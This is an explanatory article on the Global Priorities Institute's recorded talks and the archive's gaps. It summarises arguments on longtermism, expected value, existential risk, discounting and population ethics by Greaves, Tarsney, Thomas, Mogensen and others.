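# Recorded seminars and workshop talks of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute

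## What the institute recorded and what survives

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how someone with limited resources can do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally. They called this global priorities research. The institute opened in January 2018 with £2 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a social movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others.) The philosopher Hilary Greaves was the founding director. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, followed in 2023. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*,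 she promised more empirical economics, a move into psychology and some thought about what the institute could add on AI. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its closing notice.

For much of its life the institute's main theme was longtermism, the view that the best options open to us are best mainly because of their effects on the very far future. The institute reported that in the academic year 2018–19 all its researchers had at least one project centrally related to longtermism, and that everyone on the team with a doctorate was a philosopher. The older recordings largely reflect this focus on longtermism and philosophy, while the later ones give more room to economics, psychology and AI.

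### Four kinds of recording

The first series, the Global Priorities Seminar, began in October 2017, a few months before the institute formally opened, and met in person until June 2019. Oxford Talks lists it under *Global Priorities Seminars*, on Fridays at noon, with Greaves and Michelle Hutchinson as organisers. In June 2020 it returned online for four Fridays.

The Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research were larger and more private. According to the Global Priorities Institute's page of the same name, there were usually two a year, a big one in June and a smaller one in December, and attendance was mainly by invitation. The organisers preferred senior researchers for the smaller workshops because the field already had plenty of junior ones. Speakers could present very early work, even a three-minute outline of an idea. This helped them find collaborators but was poorly suited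 to YouTube, which may be part of why so few of these talks have a video.

GPI's two annual memorial lectures were public and given by established academics from other institutions. The Atkinson lecture, which GPI ran jointly with Oxford's Department of Economics, honours the economist Tony Atkinson. Marc Fleurbaey gave it in 2019, on valuing far future generations, and Daron Acemoglu in 2024, on AI and human agency. The Parfit lecture honours the philosopher Derek Parfit. Jeffrey Sanford Russell gave it in 2022, on problems for impartiality.

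The last group consists of talks that GPI researchers gave to outside audiences, at effective altruism conferences, at TED or at other universities. Some predate the institute. The earliest in GPI's *All Videos* catalogue is a talk Greaves gave in Melbourne in August 2015, more than two years before the institute opened.

An example of this last kind is a lecture that William MacAskill, a philosopher at the institute, gave to Harvard students in April 2020. In *What we owe the future*, MacAskill argued that anyone who wants to do the most good should focus on the changes to society that most improve the very long run, meaning centuries, millennia or longer. The argument has four premises: future people matter morally, there will probably be vast numbers of them, society today neglects their interests, and we can do things now to improve their prospects.

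MacAskill regarded the first three premises as fairly uncontroversial and spent most of the hour on the fourth. He compared civilisation to a cruise liner leaving London for New York, with a lone swimmer pushing at the hull. According to physicist friends of his, about a day of pushing would turn the ship enough to land it in Venezuela. The arithmetic may be right, but a real liner has a captain who checks the heading and steers back. The fourth premise depends largely on whether anything similarly corrects the course of history. MacAskill's evidence is that some changes lasted. Christianity carried its ban on infanticide into societies that had tolerated the practice, and countries that once farmed with the plough still have fewer women in paid work. These cases show that effects can last for centuries, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted which effects would last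 or what direction they would take.

### What has no recording

Together, the archived copies of GPI's video catalogue contain 43 entries. The true total is higher, since none of the copies includes Orri Stefánsson's 2021 Parfit lecture, for example, though an audio version circulates. Even so, the gaps are too large for missing catalogue entries to explain.

The first Oxford Workshop took place on 18 and 19 March 2019. Its programme, the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI workshop on longtermism*, lists 16 titled talks, but the catalogue has no video of the event. Three of the speakers were recorded giving a version of their talk later that year: Greaves on the case for longtermism, Christian Tarsney on whether we can predict far-future effects well enough to act on them, and Teruji Thomas on the moral difference between creating good lives and creating bad ones. A fourth, Philip Trammell,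 has a recorded talk from June 2019 on when a philanthropist should give, the same broad question as his workshop paper. All four were GPI researchers.

Several of the other twelve talks would be worth having. In "Washing out", Julian Jamison argued that even if the far future holds far more welfare than the near future, we should aim at it only if our actions can alter it, nobody and nothing pushes it back to where it was, and the change would not have come about anyway. He thought these conditions weaken the argument for longtermism without defeating it. Toby Ord proposed comparing long-run benefits by splitting the value of a great future into its duration, size and quality, then checking which of the three a given benefit grows with. For instance, a benefit that grows with duration is worth more the longer humanity lasts. Kevin Tobia, whose work was at a very early stage, asked whether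 existing law already supports longtermist measures and what a "Court of Generations" would do.

Papers fill some of the gaps in the record, but the live discussion is lost. For example, Antony Millner told the workshop that short-run predictions can matter much more than long-run ones if decision-makers can adjust as they go, and he published this result with a co-author in an economics journal in 2021.

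The seminar shows the same pattern more starkly. No entry in the catalogue carries the seminar label before June 2020. A talk such as Tarsney's "Non-identity, times infinity", which Oxford Talks has down for 12 October 2018, left a title and a date. Then all four of the June 2020 seminars have recordings, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Global Priorities Seminar* schedule shows:

- 5 June: John Broome argued that economists who discount later well-being thereby commit themselves to a particular ethics of population.
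- 12 June: Andreas Mogensen spoke on how much we should save for future generations.
- 19 June: Johanna Thoma spoke on how much risk artificial agents should take on our behalf.
- 26 June: Tarsney spoke on whether the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it.

The likely explanation is mundane. The pandemic had moved the seminar online, and recording a video call takes one click.

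Going online did not open up the workshops in the same way. The Global Priorities Institute reported that 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside took part in three online workshops in 2020–21, and that 48 of them gave presentations. The surviving catalogue pages include no talks by those 48 people. They list two talks from the months of those workshops, one by Thomas and one by Mogensen with David Thorstad, all institute staff. Outsiders appear more often later. Three talks from the June 2024 workshop have videos, including one by the Stanford economist Charles Jones on population and welfare.

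So a viewer who judges the field by its videos, especially those from before 2022, mostly hears the institute's own researchers presenting work they were ready to show. Some of that work addresses objections to longtermism. Tarsney's 2019 talk is about the most common one, and GPI published several of Thorstad's papers against longtermism. But visitors who came to object, or to work on something else, are hard to find in the recordings.

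The latest video in the catalogue is Loren Fryxell's "Infinite Ignorance", from the 15th Oxford Workshop in December 2024. GPI kept holding events after that. *The 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, a notice from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, lists a talk by Jacob Nebel on puzzles in the ethics of procreation for 16 June 2025. *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025*, from the Oxford Department of Economics, announces a live-streamed talk by Jeffrey Ely two days later on "Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence". Neither lecture is in the archived catalogue.

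### What can still be reached

By June 2026 GPI's website had shrunk to a single page with a short history, the research agendas and a long list of publications. The video catalogue and its transcripts survive in archived copies. The videos themselves were on the institute's YouTube channel, though one introductory talk that Hayden Wilkinson gave in mid-September stayed unlisted until the following year, according to the podcast notice for Wilkinson in *Global priorities research*.

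Many of the talks are also available as audio on EA Talks, a podcast of effective altruism lectures. The podcast posted eight of them, including Stefánsson's lecture, within about two weeks in spring 2023, according to the dates on Audible. Buzzsprout, which hosts the podcast, also has Mogensen's 50-minute seminar from June 2020. Listeners can't see the slides, which matters little for an argument in plain prose but matters more when MacAskill has the audience compare bombs by looking at a green box.

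The transcripts need some care too. In GPI's version of the Harvard lecture, MacAskill says that 70% of the carbon dioxide we emit will still be in the air after 100,000 years. The edited transcript of MacAskill (2020) on the EA Forum has 7%, which must be right, since he says in the same sentence that the oceans reabsorb most of it within a few centuries. The versions also differ on when cutting growth from 2% a year to 1.8% would amount to losing half the world's wealth. GPI's has "after a couple of centuries" and the edited one has "a few centuries". The edited version is also right here, because the slower economy would be about a third smaller after 200 years and half the size after around 350. GPI's page for MacAskill's *Effective Altruism* lecture of November 2015 mistakenly contains the text of the 2020 Harvard lecture, recognisable from its opening apology for "trying times".

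The workshops have continued since the institute closed. PhilEvents listed the next one, *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, for 23 and 24 June 2026 in Oxford, almost eleven months after the closure. The organisers, again from Oxford, invited applications to attend. The topics were the ethics of transformative AI, how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and how the long-term future bears on present decisions.

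### Terms the speakers take for granted

Most of the talks assume that the audience already knows a handful of ideas, and the first is expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a donor might have to choose between a clinic that is certain to save 10 lives and a vaccine project with a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives, and the vaccine project's is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives. A donor who goes by expected value would fund the vaccine project, even though it will almost certainly fail.

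MacAskill's second premise is a claim of this kind. He said that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, which would leave us another 800,000. Even a 1% chance of lasting that long amounts to 8,000 expected years, more than the time since the first cities.

An axiological claim is about which outcomes or options are better, while a deontic claim is about what someone ought to do. The donor might agree that the vaccine is the better bet and still think it permissible to fund the clinic, or even required because of a promise. Longtermism has an axiological and a deontic version, and an argument for the first needs a further step to establish what anyone ought to do.

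On the total view, a history of the world is better the more well-being it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. If each life is scored by how well it goes, ten billion people at 8 make a total of 80 billion, and thirty billion people at 3 make 90 billion. The total view therefore ranks the second world higher, though everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the first. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. One alternative is to rank worlds by average well-being, which favours the first.

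In his June 2020 seminar, on joint work with Thomas, Tarsney suggested that the choice between these views may matter less in practice than it seems. Adding one person with well-being *w* to a population of *N* people whose average is *a* changes the average by (*w* − *a*)/(*N* + 1). If *N* is enormous, because it includes everyone our choices cannot affect, the denominator barely changes from one added person to the next. Each added person with a given well-being then changes the average by nearly the same amount, so the number of people added matters even on the average view. That view still differs from the total view, because it counts adding someone with a decent life below the average as a loss.

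An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally lasting loss of humanity's prospects. MacAskill's example of a collapse is the city of Rome, whose population shrank after antiquity and did not regain its ancient peak until about 1930. That recovery took nineteen centuries. Extinction allows no recovery, and on the total view the loss includes every good life that would otherwise have followed.

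## The case for longtermism and its reliance on small probabilities

Greaves thinks longtermism is most open to attack on MacAskill's fourth premise, that we can do things now to improve the prospects of future people. In *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves (2019) told her audience that she doubts this premise on days when she doesn't believe longtermism.

### Shivani's five billion dollars

The talk follows an imaginary philanthropist, Shivani, who has $5 billion and no favourite cause, and wants to improve the world as much as she can. Greaves makes the axiological claim that the options open to Shivani with the highest expected value get most of that value from effects more than 100, or even 1,000, years from now.

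A simple model makes this plausible. Suppose humanity has a million years left and the value of history is the sum of the value at each time. Greaves splits the million years at year 1,000, which makes the later part 999 times as long as the earlier one:

expected gain = 1,000 × (average gain per year before year 1,000) + 999,000 × (average gain per year after it)

A project that adds 1 unit a year until year 1,000 and nothing afterwards scores 1,000. A project that adds nothing until year 1,000 and then 0.002 units a year scores 1,998, although its yearly effect is 500 times smaller. Greaves adds that most donors and governments favour near-term benefits, so they have probably left any good long-term projects unfunded.

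But there may be no good opportunities to improve the far future. According to what Greaves calls the washing-out hypothesis, the expected effects of our actions fade so fast that near-term effects outweigh long-term ones. If an effect halves every century, 99.9% of its total impact occurs in the first 1,000 years, however long the future is. Greaves accepts that the hypothesis is true of some choices, such as whether to click one's fingers, but denies that it is true of all of Shivani's.

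Her reply uses an idea from chaos theory, the attractor state, which is a set of conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. If Shivani can make the world more likely to enter a better attractor state rather than a worse one, the benefit doesn't fade over time. Greaves's candidates include a world constitution, which might outlast national ones because citizens would have no foreign example to envy. Another is the values built into an AI more intelligent than humans, since such an AI wouldn't die and could move between machines. Extinction is the clearest lasting state, but the value of preventing it depends heavily on the total view. She is more sceptical about speeding up progress, because if progress eventually levels off, speeding it up helps only the people who live before then.

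Attractor states last by definition, but that doesn't guarantee that we have found one. The US constitution, Greaves's evidence for political persistence, is about 230 years old, less than a quarter of the way to year 1,000. Shivani would also need to know which state to aim for. Greaves called the list extremely speculative.

She therefore suggests that Shivani could spend half the money on research first and the other half on whatever then looks best. By her reckoning, a 20% chance of success is enough if the find is more than five times as good as the best short-term project, such as malaria nets. This leaves out the cost of the research. Let the short-term project do 1 unit of good per dollar and the find *x* units. If value is linear in money, and Shivani falls back on the short-term project when the research fails, each dollar of her original budget does on average

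½ × (0.2*x* + 0.8)

units of good. That beats 1 only if *x* is more than 6. Diminishing returns would lower the bar, and so would other donors who used the findings. The difference between five and six hardly matters if the best long-term projects are many times better, as Greaves expects. The 20% matters more, and it is only an illustration. Researchers can check whether malaria nets work by counting deaths, but they would wait centuries to check a forecast about a world constitution.

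Greaves also sketches an argument from the axiological claim to a deontic one. Shivani's sister Deepti doesn't aim to do the most good. But on plausible moral theories, personal projects and moral constraints carry less weight as the stakes rise. Here the stakes are enormous, so Deepti too ought to choose a longtermist option.

This step is hard to defend against people who refuse to add up small benefits to different people. Suppose we can either save Alice's life for certain or hold a lottery among a million people and save the winner. If we compare expected benefits person by person, Alice stands to gain a whole life and each ticket-holder a millionth of one, so we should save Alice. Future people closely resemble the ticket-holders. Greaves replies that this view is more plausible as a claim about what we ought to do than about what is better, so it doesn't threaten axiological longtermism.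 But the question here is what Deepti ought to do, and her stakes are enormous only if those small benefits add up.

### Tarsney's million-dollar grant

In the same month, Tarsney (2019) put numbers on washing out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compares spending $1 million on cash transfers to very poor people with spending it on reducing existential risk, for example through biosecurity research. The transfers buy about 3,000 quality-adjusted life years (years in full health), which he counts as 1 unit of value. He assumes the total view and expected value, which favour longtermism, but picks mostly cautious numbers. This is partly a response to rough calculations like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which start from a possible 10⁵⁴ years of future life (printed as "1054" in the transcript, which has lost its superscripts).

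The grant slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years. If humanity survives because of the grant, the benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether anyone made the grant. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the grant saved, or the arrival of a replacement, such as another intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out.

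| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the talk |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Increase in the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| *v* | Value per settled star per year, in units of 3,000 life years | 10⁵ |
| *d* | Stars per cubic light year, averaged over the region of the Milky Way | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *s* | Speed of space settlement, as a fraction of the speed of light | 0.1 |
| *r* | Annual rate of nullifying events after year 1,000 | Left open |

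The value of *v* amounts to 300 million people per star. For *p*, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for 1,000 years. He then multiplies this increase by the share of that effort that $1 million can buy, about two trillionths.

If settlement starts in year 1,000, then *t* years later humanity occupies a sphere of radius *st*, which contains *d* × (4π/3) × (*st*)³ stars. The chance that no nullifying event has happened by then is e^(−*rt*). Multiplying these by *p* and *v*, and adding up over all future times, gives

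expected value ≈ *p* × *v* × *d* × (4π/3) × *s*³ × 6/*r*⁴

because *t*³e^(−*rt*) integrates to 6/*r*⁴. (The formula leaves out life on Earth and the thinner spread of stars beyond the galaxy, which barely matter here.) With the talk's numbers, this comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵/*r*⁴. It equals the benchmark of 1 when *r* is about 0.00018, or one nullifying event every 5,500 years. If such events are rarer than that, the grant beats the cash transfers. Because of the fourth power, halving *r* makes the grant 16 times as valuable.

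Nobody knows how stable a civilisation will be in thousands of years, so Tarsney considers dividing our credence among different values of *r*. At *r* = 10⁻⁵, the grant is worth about 110,000 units. A 1% credence in that value of *r* therefore adds 1,100 units to the grant's expected value, which is enough to decide the comparison in its favour.

Larger payoffs have an even stronger effect. Settlers might surround stars with Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's whole energy output, and use the power to run simulated minds. Tarsney puts *v* at 10²⁰ in that case. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of settling space and, if it does, a 1% chance of building Dyson spheres. That is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a payoff 10¹⁵ times larger, which multiplies the expected value by 10¹¹. The threshold for *r* rises by a factor of about 560, the fourth root of that, to roughly 0.1 a year. If we give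 only 1% credence to *r* being low enough, the threshold is still 0.032.

A threshold of 0.1 is hard to accept literally. Ships at a tenth of light speed need about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and if nullifying events occur at the threshold rate, the chance of arriving before one happens is about 1.5%. The grant still has the higher expected value, because 10²⁰ is so large that almost any chance of it is enough. The chance that the grant saves humanity and Dyson spheres follow is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Tarsney acknowledged in his conclusions that the case holds up if we maximise expected value, but may depend on minuscule probabilities.

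The 2023 *Synthese* version of Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses a tougher benchmark, public health programmes that buy 10,000 life years per $1 million. Because the threshold depends on a fourth root, it falls only to 0.000135. More importantly, this version adds a full set of results for a humanity that never leaves the solar system. In that case, the grant beats the benchmark only if *r*, the annual rate of nullifying events, is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one event in about 80 million years. Even with no such events, the grant is only six times as good as the benchmark.

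Tarsney again shows that assigning small probabilities to better scenarios can still justify the grant, but a reviewer told him that the chance of Dyson spheres might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. He thought that estimate was overconfident but admitted that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The choice of *p* may matter more than any of this. Tarsney cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. That implies a *p* of 10⁻⁷ per $1 million, five million times Tarsney's own figure. With Todd's number, the Earth-bound threshold rises to 0.06 a year, and the grant is clearly the better choice even without space travel. So the reliance on far-fetched futures comes largely from a deliberately pessimistic guess about what $1 million can do today. Both guesses assume that the money reduces risk, but biosecurity research can also produce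 dangerous knowledge. If the grant raises the risk overall, *p* is negative, and a vast future makes the grant worse.

### If the risk never falls

Greaves developed her side of the case with MacAskill in *The case for strong longtermism*. The first version (2019) defended the axiological claim for a wide class of decisions. A later version added explicit estimates and a fuller deontic argument, and the paper appeared in a book in 2025. Thornley's *Summary* of the later working paper gives the main numbers. Greaves and MacAskill expect at least 10²⁴ future lives. They estimate that spending $250 billion on preventing pandemics would lower the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 2.2 million, which equals an expected 200 million extra lives per $100. Their estimates for the same amount are 300,000 lives from asteroid detection and about 0.025 from the best near-term charities.

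These results depend heavily on the figure of 10²⁴ future people. In a podcast interview, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Greaves had suggested something like 10¹⁵. With that figure, pandemic prevention still comes out ahead, at about 0.18 lives per $100, but asteroid detection falls far short, at 0.0003.

Thorstad's objection is more fundamental. Many longtermists believe that we live in a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but will fall if we get through. Thorstad argued against this hypothesis in a 2022 paper that Tarsney cites. The objection rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same, *R*, in every century. Humanity can expect to survive (1 − *R*)/*R* more centuries. If we remove this century's risk completely and leave the later risk alone, the expectation rises to 1/*R*, a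 gain of exactly one century whether *R* is 50% or 0.1%.

In the pandemic example, assuming ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of 10% per century, the $250 billion buys about 45,000 expected lives, or 0.00002 per $100. That is less than a thousandth of what the best near-term charities achieve. For pandemic prevention to do better than those charities through its effect on extinction alone, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 14,000 per century.

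Tarsney sees arguments both for and against expecting the risk to fall. Spreading to other stars would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI. A hundred years ago hardly anyone could have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, and the next few centuries may bring others. His model keeps *r* constant, but only from year 1,000, when any time of perils may well be over.

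A longtermist can also reply that the argument needs only some chance that the risk will fall. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 10²⁴ lives, pandemic prevention still saves an expected 200 lives per $100. This is a good reply for anyone who maximises expected value, but it makes the case depend on a small probability again.

Thorstad also objects to the scope of longtermism, arguing in a paper on the subject that long-term benefits don't outweigh short-term ones in most of our decisions. Greaves had already accepted this for decisions such as whether to click one's fingers, though she thought her argument might extend beyond philanthropy to public policy and career choice. More recently, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney accept that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, but they reach no firm conclusion on whether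 a more expansive form is right.

### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a talk from December 2020, Thomas asked whether a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should decide what we do, and argued that every answer has a serious drawback. The idea comes from Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, and the two published it together under the same title (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). In their example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and the chance by 0.999.

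Every swap looks like a bargain. After 10,000 of them, the prize is 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and the chance of getting it is about 0.0045%, or 1 in 22,000. You have given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die tonight. A theory of how good such gambles are must have one of three features:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain prize, however good, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the long shot better.
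- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in the chance of getting it.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Thomas sets the third option aside. Anyone who accepts the total view and maximizes expected value is reckless, because each swap multiplies the expected value by 9.99.

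Thomas's main argument against timidity involves a coin that can land heads, tails or, a trillion times less often than heads, on its edge. The first option produces *n* people with good lives on heads or edge. The second produces over a trillion times as many, but only on heads. In some case of this kind, a timid theory won't rank the second option higher, because its chance of success is slightly lower. Now suppose that the first *n* people on heads live in a distant galaxy and will exist whatever we do. We then choose only between creating *n* people on edge and creating a trillion times as many on heads, which is a trillion times as likely. The second option is obviously better if extra good lives are good at all, but the timid theory still can't rank it higher, so its verdict depends on people we can't affect.

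Recklessness does no better. An infinite prize is presumably at least as good as any finite one, so a reckless person should trade any finite paradise for any chance of an infinite payoff, however small. Recklessness also leads to contradictions when combined with the attractive principle that if you would prefer one gamble to another whatever the other pays, you should prefer it from the start. Suppose a gamble tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Every payout is finite but the expected value is infinite, so a reckless person prefers the gamble to any payout it could produce. If there are two such gambles with separate coins, the reckless person would rather have the first than whatever the second pays, so by the principle they should prefer the first from the start, but the same reasoning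 implies that they should prefer the second to the first.

One compromise is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that every outcome falls below it if we describe outcomes finely enough. They revise the rule to ignore only the best and worst tails of a gamble, except to break ties, but the result is still timid. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism still holds even if we discount small probabilities.

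The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more radical lesson in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), arguing that we can drop formal decision theory when it leads to paradox, since people managed without it for most of history. This is reasonable advice for someone facing the devil, but it helps Shivani less because she still has to decide how small a chance must be before she can ignore it.

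Thornley reports two replies from Greaves and MacAskill to the charge that they are chasing tiny probabilities. The first is that refusing to chase them also has implausible consequences. This is true, but at best it shows that the two positions are equally implausible. The second is that the probabilities may not be so tiny. Their example is spending $1 billion on giving superintelligent AI the right values, for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts on every trip to guard against much smaller risks. Tarsney's cautious *p*, scaled up to $1 billion, is 1 in 50 billion, and the paradox has real force at that probability. The two figures differ by a factor of 500,000, and neither rests on much data.

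## What is owed to people who do not yet exist

### Discounting well-being

Longtermist calculations give very different results if well-being counts for less simply because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference. In her 2019 talk, Greaves considered a rate of 1% a year and rejected it, while granting that longtermism would fail at that rate. A unit of well-being would then count for 0.37 of a unit if it came in 100 years (she gave about 0.3) and for 0.05 if it came in 300.

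She also told her audience that, with constant well-being forever, everything after year 100 would be worth about a third as much as the first century. The correct figure is 58%, because the later period accounts for e^(−0.01 × 100), or 37%, of the total and the first century for the other 63%. So if the far future starts at year 100, the discount is less decisive than she suggested. A project still gets most of its value from the later period if its yearly effect there is more than about 1.7 times its yearly effect in the first century. If the far future starts at year 1,000, its share of the total is 1 in 22,000, and the discount is decisive.

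A 1% discount sharply reduces even the enormous payoffs Tarsney considers. It cuts the value that settling the stars adds to his $1 million grant to at most 5 × 10⁻¹² units, on a scale where cash transfers score 1. Including a 1 in 10,000 chance of Dyson spheres raises that to only about half a unit.

Discounting money is a separate matter. Economists often use a formula from Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

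Here *r* is the lowest return that makes it worth giving up consumption now, *δ* is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *g* is 2% and *η* is 1, then *r* is 2% even when *δ* is zero, because people will be richer and an extra dollar will benefit them less. Only *δ* discounts well-being itself. The economist William Nordhaus sets it at 1.5%, which alone cuts the weight of a benefit a century away by a factor of more than four. Nicholas Stern, whose climate report recommended much faster emission cuts, sets *δ* only high enough to account for the chance that humanity goes extinct.

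Greaves said that every moral philosopher who has written on the topic rejects pure time preference. That includes critics of utilitarianism such as John Rawls and Simon Caney. Caney argues that someone's place in time doesn't make them less deserving, make their needs less pressing, or lower their moral status.

### Partiality towards the next generation

Andreas Mogensen thinks Caney's argument is invalid. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. His reason is agent-relative, meaning that it comes from his own relationship to her and other people don't share it. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen (2019) asked whether reasons like this could justify a positive *δ*. The title adapts a remark by Stern. The argument, which he calls discounting for kinship, goes like this:

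1. We may, and perhaps must, give our children's interests extra weight.
2. The extra weight may shrink as kinship becomes more distant, so grandchildren get less of it than children.
3. Each generation of our descendants is less closely related to us than the one before.
4. So we may give each generation's well-being less weight than that of the generation before.

Time is only a stand-in for kinship here, and kinship needn't be biological.

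The main objection, from Parfit, is that kinship adds a bonus to the concern we owe to anyone. As the bonus fades, the concern we owe our descendants falls to what we owe strangers but no lower, so the discount rate must fall towards zero. Mogensen accepts this and uses it to test discount rates. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years gives a person a weight of 1/1,710, so anyone who treats distant descendants this way should also favour one living relative over 1,710 living strangers. He considers that much clan loyalty excessive.

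One problem with a falling discount rate is that society may prefer a plan today and reject it later, even though nobody has learned anything new. Mogensen replies that we can demand consistency of a person, but hardly of a society whose members have all been replaced by people with other loyalties. This seems right, but it also means that a plan for the far future needs the consent of people who will discount differently.

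Climate change will do most of its harm in poor countries. Most citizens of rich countries are no more related to the people living there now than to those who will live there in 2150. Kinship therefore gives these citizens no reason to discount the interests of future people when they choose between cutting emissions and funding development today.

Mogensen responds by asking what everyone alive should do together. Suppose Hiroko and Nadezhda can jointly save two of three drowning people: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's son and a stranger. Hiroko alone has no reason to prefer Nadezhda's son to the stranger, but together the two women have most reason to save both sons. In the same way, all living people might together have reason to favour the next generation over later ones. The talk left open who belongs to this collective and how it can have reasons of its own. Mogensen is more confident in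 the journal version, *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), writing in the abstract that the limitations "largely fall away" for global decisions.

Even if the collective version works, it explains why the discount might start but gives no reason for it to continue forever. This matters for longtermism. If we weight everyone in the next 1,000 years 100 times as heavily as everyone later, the later period still counts about ten times as much as the first 1,000 years in Greaves's million-year model, assuming equal effects in every year.

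### The asymmetry and extinction

Discounting for kinship assumes that future people's happiness gives us some reason to act. Many people deny this when the choice determines whether those future people will exist. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) begins with extinction, which would kill about eight billion people and prevent perhaps 10¹⁶ future lives. On the total view, even a one-in-a-million chance of those future lives is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

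The procreation asymmetry blocks this reasoning. It holds that we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad, but needn't create people whose lives would be good. The usual defence is that someone with a miserable life can complain that we created them, while someone who would have been happy can't complain if we never create them.

If only complaints mattered, we would have to welcome extinction. Thomas imagines that Adam, who stands for the present generation, can either live alone at wellbeing level 10 or also create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad, at −1. Only Abel could complain, so creating the three of them seems wrong. Any long future would include some people with bad lives like Abel's, so the same reasoning counts against it. Thomas responds with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an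 act and reasons that only justify it. Eve's and Cain's happiness can't require Adam to create anyone, but it can make creating all three permissible.

Does it also justify a cost to Adam? Suppose all three newcomers would have good lives, but Adam would drop from 10 to 9. On "soft" views either choice is permissible, and on "hard" views Adam ought to stay alone. Thomas develops a hard view because he thinks it is probably the most popular kind. To compare two options, it adds up three things:

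- the effect on people who exist either way
- the difference in well-being between the people who exist in only one option, counting equal numbers on each side
- the well-being of any surplus people in the larger option, but only if their lives would be bad.

Suppose a policy raises humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 51%, and survival means 10¹⁶ more good lives. The expected number of future people rises by 10¹⁴, but they are surplus people with good lives, so they count for nothing. The policy's value is therefore the benefit to people alive today, an expected 80 million deaths avoided, minus what it costs them. That would justify a lot of spending, but far less than would be required on the total view. If a policy instead improved those 10¹⁶ lives without changing the odds of survival, the improvement would still count in full. Greaves likewise thinks that improving the future is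 valuable on almost any plausible view of population ethics.

Most of Thomas's technical work is about risk, which earlier theories of the asymmetry had barely addressed. He assumes that it doesn't matter which coin toss gives Adam which outcome, as long as the chance of each pair of outcomes (what Adam gets from one act and what he would get from the other) stays the same. He also assumes that it doesn't matter which person faces a given pair, or whether everyone gains an exact counterpart with the same interests. Together, these principles settle every risky choice once we know what to do without risk. In the hard view above, expected numbers and totals replace actual ones. Someone who maximises average well-being ends up maximising the expected total divided by the expected number of people, which isn't the same as the expected average.

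The talk covers only choices between two options, because with three or more the asymmetry can produce cycles in which each option ought to be rejected in favor of another. Thomas concluded that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even if this leaves people today somewhat worse off.

### Better lives for different people

Complaints are harder to apply when a choice changes who will exist. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Theron Pummer (2024), of the University of St Andrews, considers carbon emissions. Suppose deep cuts would leave each of us slightly worse off but make life much better for the trillions of people who will live two centuries or more from now. The cuts would also change when people conceive children, so after two centuries nobody who would have lived under business as usual would exist. If the people born under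 business as usual would have lives worth living, they could hardly complain about the emissions, since they would never have existed if we had made the cuts. Yet it seems clear that we ought to make the cuts. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

Thomas reaches the intuitive answer by matching future people by number, whoever they are. Pummer, who gave the Parfit Memorial Lecture on the subject on 12 June 2024, wants to reach the same answer from complaints alone. He also uses Gert's distinction between requiring and permitting reasons. If you can save a stranger from a boulder only by losing your legs, you have a requiring reason to save them but also a permitting reason to keep your legs, so either choice is permissible. An act is wrong if there is, on balance, a requiring reason to do some alternative and the permitting reasons to do the act instead are too weak.

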